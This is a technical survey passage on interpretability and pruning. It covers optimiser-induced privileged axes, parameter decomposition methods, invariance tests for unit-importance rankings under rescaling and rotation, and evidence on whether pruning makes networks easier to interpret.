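The usual explanation is the optimiser. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so its first step is about the same size for every weight. If two weights have gradients of 3 and 0.1, Adam moves both by one unit, a step of (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradients become 2.05 and 2.19. Adam again steps by (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in either coordinate system.

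Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this inside attention, where rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves their products unchanged. Singh trained copies of a transformer that differed only by such rotations. Under gradient descent, the copies kept computing the same function, apart from rounding. Under Adam, they differed from the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%. Adam is sensitive to the directions of the axes, but not to their order or signs.

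Adam also benefits from the standard coordinate axes of weight space. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains transformers less well when the weight space is randomly rotated, and that the damage grows as the rotation mixes more of the network. Convolutional ResNets were much less sensitive. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also found that Adam did significantly worse on a rotated loss when training a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters.

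These experiments concern weights during training, but traces also appear in the residual stream, where a few coordinates take far larger values than the rest. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that removing these outlier dimensions significantly harms performance, and cites the hypothesis that the optimiser causes them. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports this hypothesis by showing that the outliers almost disappeared when a modified Adam tracked its gradient statistics in a rotated basis.

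So the trained axes of the stream are not arbitrary in a model trained with Adam, and there is some justification for ranking the outlier dimensions first. The evidence reveals little about the thousands of ordinary coordinates, and de Varda and colleagues found that the models' own axes matched across models only slightly better than randomly rotated ones. The evidence also concerns how training shaped the network. A rotated copy of the finished model makes the same predictions without any outlier dimensions, so the computation that uses them can also be done in other coordinates.

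### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

The alternative is to score directions that move with the coordinates. If we write all the weights of a network as one list, a direction in parameter space is another list of the same length, which may change many weights at once. To get its first-order score, we multiply each entry by the gradient for that weight and add the results. Rotating the stream rotates the entries and the gradients in the same way, so the sum doesn't change. In the table with 3 and 0.1, the direction that holds the first row has the same score before the rotation, when it is (3, 0), and after it, when it is (2.12, −2.12).

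The difficulty is choosing the directions. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which learns them from the trained network. It starts with a chosen number of components, each a full set of weights for the network, and trains them in four steps:

1. Make the components sum to the network's actual weights, by penalising the squared difference.
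2. For each input, estimate how much each component matters to the output, using the entry-times-gradient score.
3. Add up only the few components with the highest scores, run the network with those weights alone, and penalise any change in its output. In some experiments, changes in hidden activations count too.
4. Penalise each active component for the rank of its matrices, meaning the number of independent input directions to which they respond.

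The aim is a short description of what the network does on each input. Because the rank can't be trained directly, APD penalises a sum of powers of the singular values. All the biases form one extra component that is always active.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy models whose mechanisms they knew in advance. One model compresses 5 input features into 2 hidden dimensions and reconstructs them, which works because few features are present at once. APD found one component for each feature. The components' directions matched the true weights with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but their lengths were about 11% too short. A singular value decomposition could not have found all 5 components, because a matrix that passes through 2 dimensions has only 2 singular directions.

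Another model computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so most neurons take part in several computations. APD learned a component for each of the 100 functions. When Braun and colleagues switched off half the components at random, the output barely changed if the component for the active input stayed on, but changed greatly if it didn't. But some components also carried part of a second function. This happened more often in the last model, which spreads the same 50 neurons over two layers, although APD still found components that span both layers.

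APD relies on different inputs using different parts of the network. In the example network, both input coordinates are almost never zero, so every input uses both units. As a single component, the network has an incoming matrix of rank 2 and an outgoing matrix of rank 1, for a total rank of 3. Splitting it into one component per unit raises the total to 4, because both components are always active. APD would therefore leave the network whole, even though one unit contributes 15 times as much as the other. If only one input coordinate were nonzero at a time, each active component would have a total rank of 2, and APD would split the network.

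APD still depends partly on how the weights are written down. Rescaling a hidden unit changes the penalties on squared differences and singular values. Switching a component off sets its weights to zero, so in version D the component with unit 1's incoming weight would be needed for every input to offset the bias of 20. The choice of axes could also affect the result if the components are trained with Adam.

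Braun and colleagues acknowledge that layers are "still slightly privileged". Matrix rank has no meaning without the division into layers, so a computation spread over two layers can have a higher total rank, and a higher penalty, than an equivalent computation in one. They wanted a measure of simplicity that ignores this difference but had not found one. They also describe APD as suitable only for toy models, because each component takes as much memory as the whole network and the results depend heavily on the training settings.

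### Random and adversarial ablations

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced later in 2025, deals with the memory problem by using smaller parts. Each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix and has rank 1, so it reads one input direction and writes one output direction. The other main change, described in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025), is that SPD doesn't use gradient scores or a fixed number of active parts. It instead trains a small auxiliary network to predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same, so a subcomponent stays intact if its importance is 1 and can be scaled by any number from 0 to 1 if its importance is 0.

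Christensen and Smith adapted SPD to transformers and tested it on a two-layer model that has to find an earlier marker in a sequence and repeat the symbol after it. The decomposition used one subcomponent in each of five attention matrices and 11 in the sixth, which has to transmit the symbol's identity out of 128 possibilities. They also decomposed the weights of GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant's sport and one about Tiger Woods's. Suppressing two directions in the first feed-forward block, one for "obe" and one for "Bryant", made "basketball" much less likely and left the sentence about Woods largely unaffected. With so little data, the result shows that a narrow edit is possible but is weak evidence of how the model stores facts in general.

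Randomly chosen strengths rarely include the most damaging combination, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added a search for it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), adjusts the strengths of the supposedly unimportant parts to change the model's predictions as much as possible, and trains the decomposition to withstand these adjustments. It also penalises subcomponents that are often active, because a single rank-1 matrix can hold two unrelated mechanisms.

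Two units that both compute ReLU(x1), with outgoing weights of 5 and −5, were a problem for earlier scores because they can be removed together but neither can be removed alone. Bushnaq and colleagues count two such parts as important, since they require that unimportant parts can be removed in any combination. But a decomposition into directions can treat both units as one direction. Their incoming weights form a single rank-1 matrix, and changing its strength changes both activations equally, so their contributions still cancel and the direction has an importance of zero.

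Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents available for the model's 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token. To test whether the number used simply depends on the number available, they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders, which approximate a layer with a dictionary of learned features, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The stable count for VPD is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that each run finds the same subcomponents.

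The decomposition is only partly faithful. Giving the unimportant parts random strengths raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, the level the original model had reached after 27% of its training. A 20-step search for the worst combination of strengths produced predictions with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's, where 0 means identical. A 160-step search raised the divergence to 25, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts still destroy the model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but don't claim to know how much is enough.

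The clearest advantage of VPD over a ranking of standard parts is in attention. Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous word, and the textbook example in this model is a head in the second layer. VPD attributes the behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each with substantial weights in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent words, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect. A ranking of heads would have put the textbook head first and split the rest of the mechanism among neighbouring heads.

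## How to test whether a ranking survives

A direct way to test a ranking is to rewrite a trained network so that it still computes the same function, score both versions, and see whether the ranking changes. The earlier sections used algebra to find which changes affect each score, but some scores are too complicated for that, and software can behave differently from the formula, as the one-vector estimate of Optimal Brain Damage does.

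### The procedure

Kim sets out a test of this kind for gradient scores, and Asiaee uses a similar one for hidden units. A general version has six steps:

1. Name the changes that the ranking should survive.
2. Build a copy of the network with one of these changes.
3. Confirm that the original and the copy give the same outputs.
4. Score both, using the same data and the same random seeds.
5. Compare the kept sets and the full rankings.
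6. Prune both and compare the outputs of the pruned networks.

The changes in step 1 depend on the architecture. They include reordering and rescaling the hidden units in a ReLU network, and rotating the residual stream in a language model with RMSNorm.

Each change needs its own copy of the network. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) warns that a measure can be unaffected by rescaling and still depend on the parameterization in other ways. Path magnitude, for example, gives the same ranking in versions A and B but reverses it in version C.

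In step 2, baselines and replacement values have to change with the network. Otherwise a method can fail the test unfairly, as integrated gradients does when its baseline stays fixed.

Kim stops the test if step 3 fails, because the ranking could then have changed because the function the network computes changed. Rounding always causes small differences in the outputs. The largest that Asiaee found was below 0.00001, and in one of Kim's tests on GPT-2-large, rounding changed 0.05% of the next-token predictions.

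Agreement on a sample of inputs does not prove that two networks compute the same function. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained a digit classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. Comparing its outputs with the original's on ordinary pictures does not reveal the change. Their similarity measure compares weights and equals 1 only if two models compute the same function up to a positive factor, but it requires networks that use products instead of ReLUs. For a change with a known formula, such as hidden-unit rescaling, the algebra guarantees agreement on every input, so step 3 is needed only to catch programming errors and rounding.

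### Comparing two rankings

If two kept sets each have k parts and share m of them, their Jaccard overlap is m/(2k − m). Kim also reports m/k, which gives higher numbers. In the typical test of attention heads, the top three before and after rescaling shared one head, so m/k was 0.33 and the Jaccard overlap was 0.2.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole order. If there are n parts without ties, and d is the difference between a part's two ranks, the correlation is

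1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The rank correlation and the overlap between kept sets can disagree. Suppose a researcher keeps five units out of ten. If the fifth and sixth units swap places, the correlation is still 0.99, but the overlap falls to 0.67. If the order reverses within the top five and within the bottom five, the overlap is still 1, but the correlation falls to 0.52. The overlap is more relevant to someone who will interpret the kept set, and the correlation is more relevant to someone who hasn't yet decided how much to prune.

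Neither measure shows how much damage the disagreement does. In Kim's test on ELECTRA, pruning left one version near chance accuracy and the other almost intact, even though the two sets of 22 removed heads shared 18. That overlap of 0.69 was the highest in the 14 tests of this kind, yet the gap in accuracy was the largest. On film reviews, mild rescaling changed the set of removed heads but hardly affected accuracy. Step 6 should therefore compare the pruned networks' outputs on each input as well as their overall accuracy.

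Pruning both versions is useful even if the kept sets are identical. Suppose a method deletes unit 1's incoming weight in versions A and D of the example network. The kept sets match, but pruned A computes 3·x2 and pruned D computes 3·x2 + 2, because the bias of 20 is still there.

Rescoring after each round of pruning does not remove the dependence on scale. Kim tried this with RoBERTa on paraphrase recognition, removing the top-ranked heads in several rounds. The final sets of removed heads had an overlap of 0.24, and the accuracies differed by 13.5 percentage points.

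### Four controls

An overlap means little until we know what chance would give. If two people each keep a random half of the units, any given unit has a probability of 1/4 of being in both sets and 3/4 of being in at least one. The expected overlap is therefore about (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. If each keeps a share r of the units, it is about

r² / (2r − r²) = r / (2 − r)

The overlap expected by chance is 0.14 when each set holds a quarter of the units and 0.6 when each holds three quarters. After light pruning, two kept sets overlap heavily whichever scores are used, so comparing the removed sets is more informative. When 15% of the units are removed, the chance overlap is 0.74 for the kept sets but only 0.08 for the removed ones.

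A second control is to score the unchanged network again with a new random seed or a new sample of data, to see how much the ranking varies from the scoring alone. Plain magnitude scores do not vary, but a curvature estimate from one random vector may vary a great deal.

A researcher can test the scoring code by reordering a layer's units. This means permuting the rows of one weight matrix and the matching columns of the next, scoring the reordered network, and putting the scores back in the original order. They should match the original network's scores up to rounding. If pruning keeps a different set of units, the code has probably mixed up the units or is breaking ties by position.

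Finally, the rescalings should include both random ones and the worst one the researcher can find. A single rescaling can mislead, as versions A and B show. Ranking by variance puts unit 1 first in both, so the score passes the test, but enlarging unit 2 by any factor above 2 would reverse the order. If we draw a factor for each unit at random between 0.01 and 100, evenly on a logarithmic scale, 43% of draws reverse the order. With factors between 0.5 and 2, only 12.5% do.

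For some scores, a formula gives the worst case. Asiaee proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of units by variance, as long as every variance is above zero. Dividing each unit's activation by its standard deviation makes all the variances equal, and multiplying each result by a chosen factor then sets the order. Kim used a similar calculation to reverse the ranking of attention heads in DistilBERT.

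A worst-case test needs realistic limits on the scaling factors, however. If the factors must lie between two bounds, they can reverse the order of two units' variances only if the ratio of the larger variance to the smaller is less than the square of the ratio of the upper bound to the lower. The factors that would balance the attention weights in Kim's public models lie between 0.837 and 1.077. Factors in that range can reverse two variances only if one is less than 1.66 times the other, so they could not reverse the two units in the example, whose variances differ by a factor of 4. In Kim's 324 tests on DistilBERT, mild rescaling left an average of 79% of the top three heads in place, and aggressive rescaling left 51%.

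### A complete test: Causal Mechanism Reduction

In Asiaee's framework, a trained network is a causal model and each hidden unit is a mechanism. Pruning replaces some mechanisms with constants, or with formulas that use the kept units, and folds the replacements into the neighbouring weights and biases. Logits are a classifier's raw outputs, before it converts them to probabilities. The logit-distortion score is the variance of a unit's activation times the squared norm of its outgoing weights. This is the same score that ranked the example's units correctly in all four versions.

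Asiaee tested the scores on two image classifiers. One was a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with 256 units in its last hidden layer. The other was a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100, with 64 channels in that layer. Asiaee selected half of the units with each score, before and after multiplying each unit's activation by a random factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. The factors were drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between the two selections over ten draws.

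| Network | Range of factors | Logit distortion | Variance | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.01 to 100 | 1.000 | 0.346 | 0.359 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.1 to 10 | 1.000 | 0.371 | 0.378 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.01 to 100 | 1.000 | 0.374 | 0.352 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.1 to 10 | 1.000 | 0.389 | 0.361 |

A random selector gave 0.333 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.356 for ResNet-56, close to the predicted third. Selections by variance and magnitude after rescaling by factors from 0.01 to 100 therefore matched those made before rescaling about as well as two random selections match each other. Because variance grows with the square of the factor, rescaling can change the ratio of two variances by up to 10⁸, which outweighs the original differences between units.

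The overlap of 1.000 follows from the proof of invariance, so for that score the experiment mainly checks the code. The results for the other two scores show how badly they can fail, but don't measure failure in practice, because the factors are far larger than the imbalances in Kim's public models.

### Interchange interventions

Two kept sets can differ without either being wrong, for instance if the network contains duplicate units. Asiaee therefore also tested whether a pruned network still behaves like the original when someone interferes with its hidden units. This uses interchange interventions:

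1. Run the original network on two inputs.
2. Copy the activations of some kept units from the second run into the first, and let the network finish its calculation.
3. Make the same replacement in the pruned network.
4. Check whether both networks now predict the same class.

The share of cases in which they agree is the interchange accuracy. It is a stricter test than ordinary accuracy because the mixed activations may put the network in states that no single input produces. Researchers who learn a flexible translation between two networks can find high agreement even for a network with random weights. Asiaee's test avoids this known problem by using a fixed translation, in which each kept unit corresponds to itself.

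A theorem connects the agreement to logit distortion. If the leading class in the original network is ahead by more than 2ε, and pruning changes no logit by more than ε, then the leading class stays the same. With D as the average squared change in the logits, added up over the classes, it follows that

share of disagreements ≤ share of cases with a lead of 2ε or less + D/ε²

For example, if the lead is always at least 2 and D is 0.05, the networks agree in at least 95% of cases. D must be measured by removing all the pruned units together, because single-unit scores omit interactions between units.

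The table gives the interchange accuracy without any rescaling, based on 2,000 swaps per test.

| Units kept | CIFAR-10: logit distortion | CIFAR-10: variance | CIFAR-10: random | ResNet-56: logit distortion | ResNet-56: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.628 | 0.620 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.666 | 0.538 | 0.369 | 0.361 |
| 25% | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.378 | 0.159 | 0.152 |

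Logit distortion and variance are both much better than random selection, but the gap between them is small. On the CIFAR-10 network, the differences at 75% and 50% are smaller than their variation between runs. In ten runs on MNIST with half of 512 units kept, logit distortion led by 0.006, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. It did preserve the predicted probabilities slightly better, by a statistically significant margin. On a network trained to compute a small logical formula, logit distortion led by 0.004 when half of the units remained, and variance led by 0.013 when a quarter did.

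Rescaling widens the accuracy gap between logit distortion and variance. With scale factors from 0.01 to 100 and half of the CIFAR-10 network's units kept, logit distortion was ahead by 0.131. If accuracy with logit distortion stayed at about 0.675, accuracy with variance fell to about 0.54, about the same as with random selection. The evidence therefore favours logit distortion for networks that someone may have rescaled, but gives little reason to prefer it in an ordinary trained network.

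In Asiaee's experiment on DeiT-Tiny, random selection did as well as every score after retraining, so accuracy after retraining could not have validated any of the scores or shown whether their rankings survive.

### Rotating the hidden states of language models

*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) applied the same kind of test to rotations, using parallel analysis as the measurement. Parallel analysis estimates how many directions in a set of hidden states carry real structure. It compares the variance along each principal component with the variance in a shuffled copy of the data. Each coordinate's values are shuffled separately, which preserves that coordinate's distribution but destroys the correlations between coordinates.

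An example with two coordinates shows the problem. Suppose all the variation lies along the first coordinate, with a variance of 4. Shuffling only reorders its values, so the shuffled data also have a variance of 4, and parallel analysis finds no structure. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate has a variance of 2 and the two are perfectly correlated. Shuffling destroys the correlation, so with many data points the largest variance along any direction in the shuffled data is only slightly above 2. The unshuffled data still have a variance of 4 along one direction, so parallel analysis now counts one component.

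Karasan proves that no shuffling method that treats all rotations alike can solve this. A rotation can turn any direction into a coordinate, so a method that preserves the distribution of each coordinate and treats all rotations alike must preserve the distribution along every direction. Those distributions together determine the whole set of data points, including the correlations that shuffling was meant to remove.

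The experiments covered five language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, three collections of questions and five rotations per model. Karasan used the component count in a score for deciding whether a retrieved text contained the evidence needed to answer a question. In the typical comparison, rotation changed the count for 79% of texts and the decision for 26%. The median change in the count was 2, on counts of about 39. Karasan did not adjust the decision threshold after rotating, so part of the 26% may reflect a general shift in the scores. But rotation also reversed the order of two texts for the same question in 10% of cases, which a new threshold could not correct.

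Two controls make this a strong result. Repeating the analysis with a new random seed and no rotation changed the count for only 74 of 1,200 texts and changed no decisions. The instability also wasn't due to the software standardising each coordinate first. When Karasan only subtracted the means, so that rotation left the variances along the principal components unchanged, 1,141 of 1,200 counts still changed, so the shuffled reference must have been responsible.

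Karasan also tried two scores that use only inner products between hidden states, which rotation preserves. Rotation changed these scores by less than 0.0000001. They distinguished the two kinds of text about as well as the original score, with values of 0.697 and 0.712 compared with 0.703, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Implementation invariance as an axiom

Implementation Invariance, the axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues that equivalent networks should give each input the same attribution, provides a theoretical basis for these tests. Gradients with respect to the inputs satisfy it because of the chain rule. If the output f depends on an input g through some intermediate quantity h, then

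∂f/∂g = ∂f/∂h · ∂h/∂g

and the result is the same whichever intermediate quantities the network uses.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that layer-wise relevance propagation breaks the axiom, because it replaces gradients with finite differences, which do not obey the chain rule in general. This does not apply to the basic rule in a ReLU network, which equals activation times gradient, but it does apply to some variants. Compare these two networks, with inputs that are never negative:

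y = ReLU(3·x1 + x2)

y = ReLU(4·x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1)

Both networks compute 3·x1 + x2. When both inputs are 1, the output is 4, and gradient times input assigns 3 to x1 and 1 to x2 in both networks. A relevance rule that counts only positive contributions assigns the same scores in the network with one unit. In the other network, it passes all 4 units of relevance to ReLU(4·x1 + x2), which divides them in the ratio 4 to 1, so x1 gets 3.2 and x2 gets 0.8.

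Sundararajan and colleagues intended the axiom to be combined with three other requirements: the attributions must add up to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline, an input with no effect must get zero, and the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks must be the same weighted sum of the two networks' attributions. They cite a proof that only path methods, which add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input, always satisfy all four conditions.

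Even these conditions don't determine a single method, because averages over several paths can satisfy them too. For the function min(x1, x2) at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the straight path it follows. The Shapley value assigns half to each input, because it averages over both orders of adding them. Neither answer depends on how the network computes the minimum, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the choice between them is somewhat subjective.

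### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, propose a much broader use of invariance. They argue that existing definitions of interpretability are too vague to test, and suggest four conditions:

- Inference equivariance: a user who translates the input into familiar terms and predicts the result gets the same answer as someone who runs the model and translates its output.
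- Information invariance: the model can reduce its input to a much smaller summary without losing information relevant to the task.
- Concept-closure invariance: the model's concepts apply to the same objects as the user's concepts.
- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a class, such as linear models, that the user can reason about.

Barbiero and colleagues regard sparsity as one way to meet the second condition, so pruning could help. But the conditions are about how a model relates to its user. Versions A and B make identical predictions, so a user can predict both equally well, even if a score ranks their units differently. Testing rankings under rescaling therefore adds to this proposal rather than following from it.

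Barbiero and colleagues discuss three objections to their definition of interpretability. The first is that interpretability may depend too much on the user and the task for a universal definition. They reply that three of their conditions refer to the user explicitly. The second is that some aspects of interpretability, such as simplicity, may not reduce to symmetries. They reply that researchers can add or refine conditions later. This is their weakest reply, because a definition that can always be extended is hard to refute. The third is that the mathematics may put people off, and they reply that each condition has an intuitive version. They also acknowledge that checking the first condition directly is impractical. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, which is why they need the smaller summary.

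Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also object that the proposal doesn't specify how a violation leads to a concrete failure, and that a preference for symmetries that suit humans could cause researchers to overlook structure the model relies on. For rankings, Kim and Asiaee's experiments largely answer the first objection, since they trace a violation to different kept sets and different accuracy. No comparable evidence exists for the four conditions about users. The second objection also applies to pruning, because a score for individual units will miss a mechanism spread over many of them.

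Joshi and colleagues prefer to ask what can be identified from the evidence. They group together all hypotheses that the available tests cannot distinguish. A quantity is identifiable up to these groups if it has the same value for every hypothesis in a group and a different value for each group. How fine the groups need to be depends on the purpose. They suggest that steering a model's behaviour may only require finding the right subspace, while editing a particular fact requires finding the individual elements.

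### Why passing is not enough

The tests so far cover only half of that definition, that a score stays the same when the function does. A score that gives every unit the same number passes all of them but gives no information about the network. If software breaks ties by position, it will keep unit 1 in all four versions of the example network, for a Jaccard overlap of 1.000, and discard the unit that produces almost all of the output. The rank correlation is undefined when all the scores are equal, which is a warning sign. Reordering the units would also expose the problem.

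Detecting less obvious failures requires tests that should change the ranking in a known way. One test adds a unit that is always zero on the data but has a large outgoing weight, and this unit should rank last. Another changes the data range so that a different unit should rank first, a change that scores ignoring the data can't reflect. The kept set should also preserve the network's behaviour better than random sets of the same size, without retraining. Asiaee's interchange results include this comparison, and both variance and logit distortion do better than random selection.

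In the next table, "same" means that the change cannot alter the ranking, and "can change" means that it alters the ranking in at least some networks. The entries for Wanda hold when it compares weights within each unit, and the entries for the input origin hold when the ranking excludes biases. In the rotation column, unit scores are for feed-forward neurons, whose activations stay the same when the residual stream rotates.

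| Score | Hidden-unit rescaling | Input units | Input origin | Rotation of the residual stream | Responds to the data range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | Can change | Can change | Same | Can change | No |
| Lookahead | Same with one hidden layer | Can change | Same | Can change | No |
| Path magnitude | Same | Can change | Can change | Not defined | No |
| Singular values of a weight matrix | Can change | Can change | Same | Same | No |
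| Wanda | Same | Same | Can change | Can change | Yes |
| Raw gradient of a weight | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change | Yes |
| Weight times gradient | Same | Same | Can change | Can change | Yes |
| Optimal Brain Damage, exact | Same | Same | Can change | Can change | Yes |
| Activation times gradient of a unit | Same | Same | Same | Same | Yes |
| Variance of a unit | Can change | Same | Same | Same | Yes |
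| Variance times squared outgoing norm | Same | Same | Same | Same | Yes |
| Measured effect of replacing a unit by its mean | Same | Same | Same | Same | Yes |
| Original KAN score | Can change | Same | Same | Not defined | Yes |
| *KAN 2.0* attribution | Same | Same | Same | Not defined | Yes |
| ShapKAN | Same | Same | Same | Not defined | Yes |
| The same number for every unit | Same | Same | Same | Same | No |

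## Checking that the pruned network is easier to interpret

A score can pass every test in the previous section and still leave a network that nobody understands. If we remove whole units from one layer without retraining, the remaining units in that layer respond to the same inputs as before. A unit that responded to both dogs and bicycles still does, so pruning can make the layer's average unit easier to interpret only by removing units that are hard to interpret.

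A pruned network can also be easy to read but misrepresent the original. In version B of the example network, magnitude pruning removes unit 2 and leaves 0.2·x1. This is as easy to read as the 3·x2 left after pruning version A, but it omits the term that produces nearly all of the output. A measure of readability therefore needs to be paired with a test of faithfulness, such as interchange interventions.

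### What single units respond to

To test how interpretable a unit is, researchers can show people images that activate it strongly or weakly and ask them to predict its response to new images. The Mechanistic Interpretability Score automates this test by measuring how similar the images look. Von Rad and Seuffert (2024) used this score in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* to compare versions of the image classifier GoogLeNet pruned by different amounts. The correlation between the score and the amount of pruning was only 0.092.

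The score evidently misses part of what people mean by understanding a network. Some of the networks scored well even though their predictions were close to random. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that a network that mainly distinguishes colours could have very predictable units and still classify almost nothing correctly. The final layer's units, one for each class, scored low, although they should be the easiest to predict.

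Most of these networks were retrained for 50 passes, which can itself change the units. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, measured this effect by giving an unpruned vision transformer, DeiT-III, the same retraining as the pruned versions. For each of 100 classes, Zhang took the 50 most important units in the last block and measured how well each one separated that class from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.853 in the original network, 0.791 after pruning 70% of the weights with Wanda and retraining, and 0.773 after retraining alone. Compared with retraining alone, pruning seems to have made the units slightly more specific, though they were still less specific than in the original network. In a second transformer, DeiT-B, pruning had the opposite effect.

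### Saliency maps and concepts

In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025), Suwal, Clifford and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes. In each round they removed the smallest weights, reset the others to their values before training, and retrained the network. Accuracy was 84.2% without pruning and 84.0% with 70% of the weights removed.

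One study measured how strongly each saliency map concentrated on a few pixels, and how quickly the network's accuracy fell when the map's highest-scoring pixels were removed. A faster fall suggests a more faithful map. Maps based on plain gradients were most faithful at 20% pruning, while those based on integrated gradients were most faithful at 50% to 70%.

Suwal and colleagues also split the network's activations on parachute images into recurring patterns, or concepts, and looked at the image patches that matched each one. With up to 20% of the weights removed, the main concepts were recognisable, such as bright canopies against the sky. From 30% onward, the concepts increasingly included water and unrelated textures, and at 70% most were mixed or irrelevant. Integrated gradients therefore gave their most faithful maps at the pruning levels where the concepts were least coherent. This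 evidence is limited because the researchers judged the concepts by eye and for only one class.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, tested two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. They measured how much of each saliency map fell inside the object's outline. To assess alignment with human perception, they measured accuracy on 17 sets of distorted images that people recognise almost perfectly. Saliency maps and accuracy both improved at 15% pruning in ResNet-18 and at 25.8% in ResNet-50, but at no level in the transformer ViT-B/32. Accuracy on the distorted images mostly fell as pruning increased, though less in the smaller networks.

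ResNet-18 did improve on silhouettes in pruning rounds 1, 8, 10, 12 and 14, but this scattered pattern could easily come from variation between retraining runs. Both measures are also indirect. A faithful map should mark the background if the network relies on it, and a network can match human accuracy while making quite different mistakes than humans do.

Zhang found that pruning can also make saliency maps seem better by making the network more fragile. When Zhang deleted pixels in the order given by the map, confidence fell faster in the pruned networks than in the original, which is normally taken as evidence of a better map. But it also fell faster when the pixels were deleted in random order. The map's advantage over random order shrank from 0.18 in the original network to 0.14 at 70% pruning and 0.01 at 90%, so the maps had not become more accurate. The gains on ImageNette need the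 same comparison with random deletion.

### Features learned by sparse autoencoders

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers use sparse autoencoders instead of interpreting units directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model may stop working when pruning changes the activations.

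Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, relate this damage to the choice of pruning score. If pruning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, it changes the layer's output by ΔW·x. They prove a limit on the autoencoder's error after pruning, which grows with the average squared size of this change:

average of ‖ΔW·x‖² = tr(ΔW · Σ · ΔWᵀ)

Here Σ is the matrix of average products of pairs of inputs, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Magnitude pruning minimises this quantity only if all inputs are equally large and uncorrelated. Wanda accounts for the diagonal of Σ, and SparseGPT approximately accounts for the whole matrix.

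Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights of four language models and tested existing autoencoders on the pruned models, without retraining the models or the autoencoders. The table gives average scores for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, and higher scores are better. The scores in the last two rows measure whether switching off chosen features still has the intended effect on what a simple classifier can read from the activations.

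| Measure | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance explained | 0.876 | 0.778 | 0.851 | 0.828 |
| Removing an unwanted association, such as gender with profession | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Removing one concept without affecting others | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

Magnitude pruning harmed the interventions far more than it harmed the reconstruction of the activations. The theory explains why magnitude comes last, but not why Wanda beats SparseGPT here. The results include exceptions to this ordering, although Gupte and colleagues say there are none. In Mistral 7B, for example, magnitude pruning did not change the score for removing an association.

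A model can also keep its features while losing much of its ability to predict text. The pruned Gemma model had a perplexity of 212 with Wanda and 141 with SparseGPT, although Wanda preserved the features better. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found a similar mismatch in Gemma 3 1B with 30% of the weights removed. The researchers trained new autoencoders on the pruned models and counted how many of the original features had a close match. Wanda preserved 67% of the features and magnitude pruning preserved 52%, but perplexity was 822 with Wanda and 333 with magnitude pruning. The gap in preserved features was largest in Gemma 2 2B, where 79% survived Wanda and 21% survived magnitude pruning.

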